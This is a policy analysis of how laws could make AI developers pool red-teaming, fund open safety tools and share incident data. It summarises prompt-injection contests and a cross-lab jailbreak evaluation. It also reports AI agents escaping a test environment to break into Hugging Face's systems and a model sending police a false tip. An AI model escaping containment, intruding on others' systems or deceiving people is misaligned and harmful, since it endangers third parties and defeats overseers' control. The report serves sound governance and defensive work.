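An American statute covering all three safety goods would have the best chance in court if each part could stand without the others. A levy is the least vulnerable part. Congress should name the levy's purposes, limit the total to what those purposes cost, base each developer's share on current activity, and leave the final decision to an agency. Senators should also reserve the money for the safety programme, because bills that raise general revenue must start in the House. The Court held in *United States v. Munoz-Flores* (1990) that a charge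 funding a specific programme is not such a bill.

The reporting rules should require facts about a developer's own models and state in advance who will see them. Congress should also collect evidence that the lack of particular facts has put people in danger, because California lost part of *NIFLA v. Becerra*, a case about notices in pregnancy clinics, for lack of such evidence. If the government wants to give valuable test data to rivals, it should offer payment or make sharing a condition of a licence that grants a special benefit. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, the Supreme Court held that permission to sell raisins was not such a benefit.

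Inspections should normally begin with an order the developer can contest, and government staff or neutral contractors should carry them out. In the EU, lawmakers would also have to explain why a less intrusive rule wouldn't work, and put the method for calculating any fee in the right kind of legal act.

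## Can red-teaming be pooled by law?

It would be much easier for a law to make AI developers share the cost of red-teaming test suites than to make them open unreleased models to each other. Chemical companies already share testing costs under laws that a legislature could adapt.

### What developers can pool

| What developers could pool | What a law might require | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
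| Testers | Lending staff or funding a common team | Few people have the skills |
| Model access | Opening a model to outside testers | Testers may learn trade secrets |
| Test methods | Sharing test questions, simulated workplaces and scoring software | Developers may train models to pass known tests |
| Findings | Telling others about weaknesses | The same information helps attackers |
| Cost | Paying a share of a common budget | Developers may disagree about the shares |

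A developer can contribute to one of these without the others. For example, it could pay millions towards a test suite without ever giving outsiders access to its models.

### What pooled testing has found

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. Both relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) reports that Anthropic's models were generally good at putting their operators' instructions ahead of users' conflicting requests, but resisted jailbreaks less well than two of OpenAI's models. In tests for made-up facts, Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's refused less often but made more errors.

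Some of Anthropic's tests covered situations outside OpenAI's usual priorities, such as whistleblowing, which supports Felstead's argument that each lab has its own blind spots. But the weaknesses Anthropic found mostly matched problems OpenAI was already working on, so OpenAI may not have learned much. The companies also knew their own models better than each other's, and OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from the comparison.

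Public competitions have involved more companies and many more testers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which people tried to make AI agents do something harmful by hiding instructions in material the agents read. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute helped design the scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier, larger contest.

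| | Contest reported in 2025 | Contest reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |

Every model failed some of the tests in both contests. In the later one, the attackers' success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prizes totalled only $40,000, although that leaves out staff and computing costs.

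Developers gain more from each other's findings if their models share weaknesses. To measure how far they do, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on the 13 models and two others. About 53 percent worked on the weakest model, Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, and 2.5 percent on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus during the contest had success rates of 44 to 81 percent on the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen had a 0 percent success rate on Opus.

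The developer with the best-defended model therefore has the most useful findings to give and gets the least in return. That is a reason to expect it to stay out of a voluntary pool, and for a compulsory pool to charge it less. The overlap may be smaller than these figures suggest, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another.

Each participating lab received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. The British and American government institutes received everything. The organisers published their testing software, along with 95 attacks on Qwen that hadn't worked on any closed model. So the contest fully pooled testers and methods but only partly pooled findings. Anthropic, for example, didn't receive the attacks on OpenAI's models.

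### A public tester with a right of access

A government could do the testing itself, under a law that worked roughly like this:

1. A developer tells a public institute before it releases a model above some level of capability.
2. The institute gets access to the model, with some safeguards switched off if the tests require it.
3. The institute tells the developer what it found and allows time for repairs.
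4. The institute checks whether other developers' models have the same weaknesses, and warns the developers of those that do.
5. The institute publishes whatever would not help attackers.

Without the fourth and fifth steps, the law would only make each developer's own product safer. Neither Britain nor the United States has yet given its institute the power to require the second step.

*Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that Britain's AI Security Institute depends on the goodwill of the labs. It has still found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and safety non-profits around the world use its testing tools. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British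 law. The government may soon fill that gap. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that ministers have proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let them inspect AI companies and test their systems.

The American institute is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its agreements with developers as voluntary. In May 2026, CAISSI agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It needs no agreement to test open-weight models, and has assessed one from the Chinese company Z.ai.

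President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), added a second voluntary route. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The order lets officials share these assessments with developers "as appropriate", so it permits pooling but doesn't require it. It states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing. By 10 September, the White House had finalised the details but not released them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

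Money is another constraint. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The center also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Some critics feared that politics would influence its findings, while others thought reporting to the White House might bring it more money.

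A right of access would do little on its own in the United States, because CAISI would be entitled to more models than it could afford to test. Congress could also charge developers a fee when CAISI tests their models, and could require CAISI to warn other developers.

### Sharing the cost, as chemical companies do

Three laws on chemicals and pesticides show how to make rivals pay for common tests. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can require the makers of a chemical to test it. The makers can choose one company or an outside laboratory to test for all of them. The others apply for an exemption and must pay a fair share of the cost. If the companies can't agree on the shares, the agency sets them, and its rules presume that each company should pay in proportion to how much of the chemical it produces. A company that enters the market in the five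 years after the tests, or longer if the tests took longer, can also owe a share, part of which can go to companies that contributed earlier.

The US pesticide statute gives a company exclusive use of some of its data for ten years. After that, a rival can rely on the data to register its own product if it offers to pay, a duty that lasts until the data are 15 years old. If the companies can't agree on a price within 90 days, either can demand binding arbitration. A rival that refuses to take part can lose its registration, and a data owner that refuses loses its right to payment, so neither gains much by stalling. The Supreme Court accepted the main features of this system in the Monsanto case.

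But the statute doesn't say how to calculate the price. In an early case, arbitrators ordered the chemical company PPG to pay its rival Stauffer half of Stauffer's testing costs plus a royalty on later sales. A law for AI should probably say whether a newcomer owes only a share of the costs or also a share of its profits.

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, makes companies that register the same substance share data from tests on vertebrate animals, partly to avoid repeating the tests. The companies must share the costs in a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way. If negotiations fail, the EU's chemicals agency can let the company seeking the data use it, and the data's owner can claim payment in a national court. A 2016 regulation also requires companies to itemise their costs and generally to provide for refunds when another company joins.

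A law of this kind could require five developers to pay for a $10 million test suite in proportion to their AI revenue. If a sixth developer later started selling frontier models, the law would give it access to the suite and require it to pay too.

| Developer | AI revenue | First payment | Refund when the sixth joins | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 billion | $4 million | $0.8 million | $3.2 million |
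| B | $25 billion | $2.5 million | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| C | $15 billion | $1.5 million | $0.3 million | $1.2 million |
| D | $10 billion | $1 million | $0.2 million | $0.8 million |
| E | $10 billion | $1 million | $0.2 million | $0.8 million |
| F (sixth) | $25 billion | $2 million | None | $2 million |

The sixth developer has a fifth of the six companies' combined revenue, so it pays a fifth of the cost, or $2 million, which the other five divide in proportion to what they paid. Each company ends up paying what it would have paid if all six had started together, so a developer can't avoid paying its share by waiting.

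Equal shares would be simpler than shares based on revenue, but they could keep small companies out of the market. Each of the first five companies would pay $2 million, and the sixth would pay $1.67 million, which would refund about $333,000 to each of the others. A sixth company with revenue of only $1 billion would still pay $1.67 million, compared with about $99,000 if shares were based on revenue.

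A developer can still save money by waiting if some test suites fail. Suppose the five spent $10 million on a suite that didn't work and another $10 million on one that did. A newcomer that paid $2 million for the successful suite would cover only a tenth of the total cost, despite having a fifth of the revenue. The law could count reasonable failed attempts toward the shared cost, but developers would then have a reason to exaggerate them.

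Test suites also go out of date much faster than studies of a chemical's toxicity. If this suite had lost half its value before the sixth developer joined, a fair bill might be $1 million instead of $2 million. A five-year refund period would probably be too long, and the developers would need to keep paying for new tests.

The comparison with chemicals is weaker for running the tests. When several factories make the same substance, one toxicity study can serve them all. But two developers' models are different products, and so are two versions of the same model. Cost sharing therefore suits the common test suite, while each developer could pay to run it on its own models.

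### Auditors that developers hire

Requiring every developer to hire its own auditor is easier to arrange than pooled red-teaming, because it needs no public tester or cost-sharing formula. But each company's results stay private, so five developers can pay five auditors to find the same flaw, and a sixth may never hear of it. The auditor pledges in the September accord have this limitation.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests, and to document the results. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The EU's code of practice also calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign must show compliance another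 way.

Under the code, developers report their evaluations to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks. The Office could use the reports to spot a weakness that several models share, but the code doesn't require developers to send their findings to rivals. Its recitals only mention the advantages of sharing test methods and infrastructure. Still, the Act's call for standardised methods gives developers a reason to fund a common suite of tests, since each needs something similar.

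An auditor that the developer chooses and pays may also avoid finding too many problems. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. The paper proposes an independent clearinghouse to provide accreditation and funding. If a law also required auditors to report their findings to such a body, and required the body to warn other developers, private audits would start to supply a shared good.

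### Leaks, blind spots, scarce testers and trade secrets

Pooled findings could leak, and a compulsory pool would include companies that the others don't trust. The most valuable findings are also the most dangerous, because attacks that beat a well-defended model tend to work on the rest. A public institute could limit this risk by rerunning successful attacks on every model, as the contest organisers did with a selection of theirs, and sending each developer only the attacks that worked on its own model. A developer might guess that its rivals had the same flaw, but it wouldn't know which rivals did. The institute's collection would still be a target for theft, so it would need good security before it received any findings.

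A single test suite could also leave every developer with the same blind spots. OpenAI faced a similar problem in the joint evaluation when it reused conversations its red-teamers had designed against its own models. These could easily miss weaknesses that only Anthropic's models had. Developers might also train their models to pass a known suite without making them safer in other situations.

The best reply is to treat the common suite as a minimum. Developers would keep running their own tests, and the pool would pay several independent teams and keep some tests secret. Dziemian and colleagues plan further contests with new scenarios and newer models. This costs more than one fixed suite, but making everyone's tests identical to save money would lose one of the main benefits of pooling.

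The shortage of testers is harder to fix. Taylor (2026) argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the ability to check AI systems isn't growing as fast as their capabilities. The EU code allows for this shortage by letting a developer go ahead without a qualified outside evaluator if it searched early and couldn't find one. A legal duty can increase demand for testers faster than new ones can be trained. If every developer had to hire its own auditor, they would compete for the same few people.

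Pooling makes better use of skilled red-teamers, because others can rerun an attack once one of them has found it. The contest produced five families of attacks that worked in several scenarios and on several models with only small changes. One participant was responsible for each of the first four families. A common team could spread such people's work across the industry, and prizes could help find more of them. Developers could also lend testers, as nuclear operators lend inspectors, though somebody would have to stop the testers from favouring their employers.

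The threat that access poses to trade secrets depends on the test. OpenAI tested Anthropic's models through a public interface, without needing their weights or source code. But those models had already been released, and testing an unreleased model could reveal a company's plans. Even access to a public product can cause disputes. In the month the results came out, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools over an alleged breach of its terms of service, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

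Government staff or neutral contractors would therefore be better testers of unreleased models than rivals would. Even the voluntary American scheme provides for confidentiality and limits on how officials use what they learn. REACH lets a company submit some information separately if a joint submission would reveal commercially sensitive material and substantially harm the company, but the company must explain why. A similar exception for AI could let a developer keep a trade secret out of the pool while still requiring it to pay its share and warn others about dangerous flaws.

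## Can developers be made to pay for open safety tools or supply them?

A law could more easily make AI developers pay for open safety tools than make them write good ones. It could also require them to share their fixes to tools they already use, as EU law will soon require for the components of many software products.

### Who pays for the tools now

Governments, donors and developers currently pay for open safety tools. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free framework for testing AI models, in 2024 and maintains it with Meridian Labs. British taxpayers therefore help pay for a tool that any developer in the world can use.

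ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that builds free software for finding harmful content, such as child abuse material. It started in February 2025 with $27 million for its first four years (a little under $7 million a year) from OpenAI, Google, Discord, Roblox and several philanthropies.

Some developers also release tools of their own. Meta has published Llama Guard, a model that screens requests and replies for harmful content, and Anthropic has published Petri, which uses AI agents to test how other models behave. Rivals can use both for free, but each company can stop paying to maintain its tool.

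OpenSSL, a free encryption tool, shows what can happen when few of a tool's users pay for its upkeep. In early 2014 it protected a large share of the world's websites, yet it had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Its foundation also earned money from consulting, but that mostly paid for work particular clients wanted. In April, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in released versions for two years and let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. Within weeks, thirteen technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, promised at least $100,000 a year each for three years to support OpenSSL and similar projects.

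Those companies could easily have afforded to pay earlier. More money might not have caught Heartbleed, a small coding mistake that a reviewer missed, but one full-time developer was too few. A levy for AI safety tools should therefore fund maintenance as well as new tools.

### How to set a levy

A government would first decide which tools to fund and estimate their yearly cost. It would then choose what to base the charge on, such as revenue, and divide the yearly cost by the industry's total to get a rate.

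Suppose three large and ten small developers must raise $26 million a year, almost four times ROOST's annual funding. Developer C uses as much computing power for training as B but sells much less because it publishes its models' weights. The last three columns show what each developer would pay under three formulas.

| Developer | AI revenue | Share of training compute | Equal shares | By revenue | By training compute |
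|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | 40% | $2 million | $15.6 million | $10.4 million |
| B | $30 billion | 25% | $2 million | $7.8 million | $6.5 million |
| C | $9 billion | 25% | $2 million | $2.34 million | $6.5 million |
| Each of ten small developers | $100 million | 1% | $2 million | $26,000 | $260,000 |

Equal shares are the simplest option, but they would take 2 percent of each small developer's revenue and about 0.003 percent of A's. That is hard to defend unless all thirteen developers benefit equally.

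A levy on revenue would charge every developer $260 per million dollars of sales. Tax authorities already check companies' revenue, although a company that bundles AI with its other products could dispute how much of the price is for AI. The bigger weakness is that a developer with a dangerous model and no customers would pay nothing.

A levy on training compute fits the argument that those who create more risk should pay more, because compute is a rough guide to how capable a model is. But compute becomes a worse guide as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. The government would also have to check computing records, and the levy would make it more expensive to train a model to be safer.

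Revenue therefore seems the better basis for dividing most of the cost. The law could use compute to decide which companies are covered, and could set a minimum payment for any company that trains a very powerful model. Exempting the ten small developers would raise the large developers' payments by 1 percent under the revenue levy, compared with 11 percent under the compute formula.

### Finding out what the tools are worth

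The government also has to decide whether the tools are worth $26 million, and each developer knows best how much it would benefit from them. In a voluntary scheme, as in the earlier bargaining examples, this private information can leave too little money to pay for the tools. A government that can tax developers avoids this shortfall because they can't refuse to pay.

It can get honest answers with a Clarke-Groves mechanism, named after the economists Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. It works like this:

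1. Each developer reports what the tools are worth to it.
2. The government funds the tools if the reported values add up to at least the cost.
3. If it does, every developer pays a share of the cost that doesn't depend on its report.
4. A developer whose report changes the decision also pays for the net loss this causes the others.

Suppose the tools are worth $12 million to A, $8 million to B, $5 million to C and $500,000 to each of ten small developers. Their total value is $30 million, which exceeds their $26 million cost, so the government should fund them. If each developer pays an equal share of $2 million, the twelve developers other than A together lose $6 million. Because A's report changes the decision, A pays $6 million on top of its share and still gains $4 million.

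If A reported only $9 million, it would pay the same. If it reported $7 million, the total would fall below the cost, and A would lose its $4 million gain. So A has no reason to lie. By the same calculation, B pays an extra $2 million. The government collects $34 million for tools that cost $26 million. It can't simply return the surplus to the developers, because a refund that depended on their reports could give them a reason to lie.

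| Formula for the fixed shares | Extra payments | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A pays $6 million, B pays $2 million | The ten small developers, $1.5 million each |
| By revenue | None | A, $3.6 million |
| By training compute | None | C, $1.5 million |

Under all three formulas, the government funds the tools, no developer acting alone can gain by lying, and someone ends up worse off. A Clarke-Groves mechanism can produce the efficient decision, but it can't guarantee that everyone would have agreed to it.

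Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, shows that the surplus becomes less important as the group grows. He considers a good whose cost rises in proportion to the number of parties and divides that cost equally. If the good costs k per party and is worth vᵢ to party i, that party pays extra only when

|vᵢ − k| > |(v₁ − k) + (v₂ − k) + … + (vₙ − k)|.

The left side is one party's own gain or loss, which has a fixed upper limit. The right side is the whole group's gain or loss, which in a large group almost always exceeds that limit. So it becomes very unlikely that anyone is pivotal, and the chance of any surplus falls towards zero.

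The earlier test-suite example shows how much difference compulsion makes. The suite costs $1.5 million per developer, and each developer is equally likely to value it at $1 million or $3 million.

| Developers | Chance that the best voluntary scheme builds it | Chance that a Clarke-Groves mechanism builds it | Chance of any surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 6 | 62.5% | 89% | 23% |
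| 12 | 45% | 98% | 5% |
| 100 | 2% | over 99.9% | under 0.001% |

With 100 developers, about half would gain $1.5 million each and the rest would lose $500,000 each. The suite is clearly worth building overall, but the 50 or so developers that would lose money have a reason to refuse.

A planner who knows how likely the parties are to have high or low values can balance the budget exactly. Hellwig finds that the parties could all accept such a scheme before learning their own values, but some would want to leave afterwards. He also proves that no scheme for a group of more than two can always balance the budget and make the efficient decision if it must treat everyone alike and keep working when the planner is wrong about those odds.

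A few large developers could also collude. In the equal-shares example, if A and B each added $10 million to their reports, neither would be pivotal and each would pay only $2 million. They could also inflate their reports to make the others pay for a tool that wasn't worth its cost. Hellwig notes that such coordination may prevent an efficient result even in a large population. Frontier developers already meet regularly, which gives them chances to coordinate.

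The mechanism also counts only what developers report, so the government would have to add its own estimate of the tools' value to the public. For a $26 million budget, it may be enough for an agency to consult developers, estimate the benefits and charge a published rate. The agency would sometimes fund the wrong tools, but its rules would be easier for developers to understand and harder to manipulate than the mechanism's.

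### New York's charge on large developers

From 1 January 2027, New York will charge large frontier AI developers for oversight. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, sets up an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and requires these developers to pay the office's operating expenses "in pro rata shares".

The charge applies to a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliated companies' revenue counts toward the total, so a conglomerate can't avoid the charge by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has paid its share and filed a disclosure statement. If it pays late, the office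 can hold a hearing and impose a penalty equal to the amount owed.

The law doesn't define "pro rata", so the office will probably have to choose a formula. If the office cost $6 million a year and only A, B and C were covered, C would owe $2 million if the cost were split equally, about $1.7 million if it were split by training compute, or about $500,000 if it were split by revenue.

The RAISE Act limits the charge to the cost of administering the act, so the legislature would have to add safety tools as a separate purpose before the money could fund them. The federal government may also challenge the charge. The law firm DWT, in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), considers the act a possible prime target of President Trump's order to contest state AI laws.

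### Making companies share their repairs

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers to contribute in kind. It covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that finds a security flaw in a component of its product must tell whoever makes or maintains that component, even if the component is free software, and must deal with the flaw in its own product. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share the relevant code or documentation with the maintainer.

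Suppose a company that makes video doorbells finds a flaw in a free encryption library. Under the Act, it has to tell the library's maintainers and share any repair it has made, which lets them protect everyone else who uses the library, but it doesn't have to pay them. A company that discovered Heartbleed would have had to report it, but would not have had to fund a second full-time developer for OpenSSL.

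This duty starts on 11 December 2027, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. A separate duty, to notify authorities of flaws that attackers are already exploiting, began on 11 September 2026. The European Commission's guidance of July 2026 gives three exceptions to reporting a flaw to the maintainer, as Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains:

- The manufacturer can confirm that the maintainer already knows about the flaw.
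- The component no longer has a maintainer.
- The manufacturer has stopped depending on the original maintainer for updates and repairs.

The guidance isn't legally binding. The blogger Thomas Huehn, in *Upstreaming patches and the Cyber Resilience Act*, finds it unclear whether a company must contribute the fix itself, though he thinks the law's purpose suggests it must. Maintainers may also need a licence from the company before they can safely publish its code.

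An early draft of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act might have discouraged contributions to open-source software, which it was meant to encourage. GitHub's *No cyber resilience without open source sustainability* (2023) warned that the draft would regulate any open-source project in which a company's employee could approve changes. Companies might then have forbidden their staff to contribute. The final Act doesn't apply to people who only contribute code to free software that others are responsible for. A law on AI safety tools would need a similar exemption, or volunteers and companies might stop publishing tools.

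Share-alike software licences impose a related duty through copyright. The best known is the GNU General Public License (GPL). A stricter version, the Affero GPL, also covers software that people use over a network.

| Rule | What triggers the duty | What a company must share | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13(6) | Finding a flaw in a component of its product | The flaw, and any fix it has made | The component's maintainer |
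| GPL | Distributing a modified version | The modified source code | Whoever gets the software |
| Affero GPL | Letting people use a modified version over a network | The modified source code | Those users |

A company can avoid a share-alike licence by choosing other software, so it voluntarily accepts the duty to share. That choice also limits how much these licences can improve safety. Google forbids its staff to use software under the Affero GPL, and a safety tool protects few people if large developers won't use it. Neither licence would require a developer to share a test suite that it modified and used only internally. Inspect has a permissive licence, which lets companies keep their improvements private.

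### A similar duty for AI safety tools

The Cyber Resilience Act will cover only part of the AI industry. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), it usually does not cover software that runs remotely. The Act would therefore generally exempt a chatbot that people use only in a web browser, but it would cover an AI coding assistant that customers install on their computers.

Lawmakers could write a similar rule for safety tools. If a developer using an open content filter found a type of dangerous request that the filter missed, it would have to tell the filter's maintainers. If it had already improved the filter, it would also have to share the improvement. The rule could also cover tests that contain wrong answers or that a model can pass by cheating. Maintainers would need a private channel for these reports, because a list of requests that a filter misses would also help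 attackers.

A duty to share fixes to open safety tools would be cheap, because it covers only work the developer has already done. The fixes are also likely to work, since the developer relies on them itself. But regulators would struggle to enforce the duty, because they can't easily see which flaws a developer has found in tools it uses internally. A developer could also avoid the duty by building private tools, although that would usually cost more than sharing a fix. The duty would improve existing tools without creating new ones, so it would complement a levy rather than replace it.

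A duty to publish every internal safety tool would make more code public, but much of it might be useless to outsiders. A monitoring system built around one company's servers may not run anywhere else, and a developer could comply by publishing undocumented code that nobody could maintain. The developer would also have a stronger claim that the government had taken its property.

It would be better to let developers contribute code in place of some of the levy, if the maintainers want the code. For example, C could lend engineers to a tool's maintainers and deduct the engineers' salaries from its $6.5 million compute-based bill. The maintainers would have to confirm that the work was useful before C received any credit.

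### Would a levy protect the largest companies?

A levy could help large developers keep out small ones. The risk is clearest if every developer pays the same amount, since the bill could come to 2 percent of a start-up's revenue but a much smaller share of a large developer's. A compute levy could also hurt a new company that spends heavily on training before it has many customers. If the largest payers decide how to spend the money, they may choose tools that suit their own systems.

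Exempting developers with little revenue would solve most of the cost problem. Free tools also help small developers, which would otherwise have to build or buy their own. Control is a harder problem, because the companies that pay most will expect the most influence. Reserving seats for small developers and outside researchers would help, as would publishing the reasons for each grant. Small developers that are exempt from paying should still have to follow safety rules, because a company with little revenue can train a dangerous model.

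Public money could also replace private gifts. Suppose A and B already give $10 million and $6 million a year to open tools, and both stop when the government introduces its $26 million levy. Spending on tools then rises from $16 million to $26 million, rather than to the $42 million it would reach if they kept giving. Spending is still $10 million higher, and the other eleven developers have started to pay.

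The government could let developers subtract their donations to approved tools from what they owe. A and B could then keep supporting projects they know well, and the industry would still spend at least $26 million. The approval rules would have to be strict, or developers would count work that mainly advertised their own products.

### When a weak duty makes AI less safe

Requiring one company to meet a minimum safety standard can lead another to do less for safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes a generalist company that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Both can make the product safer, and the generalist acts first.

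In the simplest version, safety is a single number, and the product's revenue equals its safety level. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table applies the paper's formulas, assuming that the two companies always split the revenue equally.

| Minimum safety required by law | Safety added by generalist | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
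| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 from the specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 from the specialist only | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 from the generalist, 1.00 from the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety. When the law requires the specialist's product to reach 0.40, the generalist can add nothing and leave the specialist to supply all the safety. The generalist loses some revenue but saves more than that in costs, and the final product is less safe than without the rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any division of revenue that gives both companies a share, some weak minimum on the specialist has this effect.

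A minimum of 0.60 raises safety, because the specialist must go beyond what the two companies would have reached on their own. But the generalist adds only enough to keep the specialist in business, and takes all the profit. Binding both companies gives the best result in the table, doubling safety and raising both profits. They couldn't have reached this result by making promises to each other, because once the generalist had done its part, the specialist would earn more by doing less than it had promised.

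The model leaves out a lot, including harm to bystanders, and assumes that the regulator can measure safety perfectly. It also assumes that safer products earn more, which may not hold for risks that customers can't see. Still, the incentive it describes seems realistic. If a law required only the companies that build on AI models to run an open content filter, an AI developer might put less effort into making its model refuse dangerous requests. Lawmakers could prevent this by also setting a minimum safety standard for the developer. They may need to do so even if they only fund the filter without requiring its use, because a good free filter could also tempt developers to cut back.

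## Can developers be made to share incident data?

Governments can make AI developers report incidents, and California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that do this. Under those laws, developers send reports to officials, but the laws do little to ensure that other developers learn from the reports.

### From an incident to a lesson

Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test and into another company's server. Several things have to happen before a rival can use that event to make its own agents safer:

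1. The developer detects what its agent did.
2. It judges whether the event is serious enough for the law to cover.
3. It reports the event to an authority.
4. Someone investigates why it happened.
5. The authority shares the lesson with other developers.

Developers can take months just to detect an incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident, as California's does, would have allowed most of that delay.

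The table compares the three laws. Its account of California's rules comes from the text of Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its account of New York's RAISE Act comes from IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, and from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
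|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk |
| What counts | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; some deception of the developer | Nearly the same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law |
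| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for developers that follow the code of practice |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
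| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, only for developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, only for developers with revenue above $500 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| What other developers learn | At most, an anonymised yearly summary written for the governor and legislature | The same, from 2028, plus anything the office considers relevant | Nothing that the law guarantees |

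California's law excludes most events at the second step because it defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. If an agent stole $900 million without hurting anyone, the theft might not count unless the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. When an event qualifies, the Office of Emergency Services must review the report. The office may pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the law doesn't require it to warn other developers. If the office reviewed an incident in February 2027, its summary covering that incident wouldn't be due until January 2028.

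New York uses almost the same definitions, so its law will probably miss the same events. But the state's new office, which large developers will pay for, can write further rules, including on what developers must disclose after an incident, so it could require more explanation without waiting for the legislature.

The EU's threshold is lower because it sets no dollar minimum for "serious harm" to property. Its penalties can also be much higher. A developer with $50 billion in revenue could owe up to $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice should also include an analysis of the cause in their reports, though they write it themselves.

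### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident is a good test of these laws because it was serious enough to alarm people throughout the industry but was not the kind of catastrophe California's legislators had in mind.

California officials said the breach didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

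OpenAI did notify the EU about the breach. But *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, notes that EU rules required neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons across the industry. The AI Office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their incidents because it judged the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). So the EU could seek more information after the breach, but that information went to a regulator rather than to other developers.

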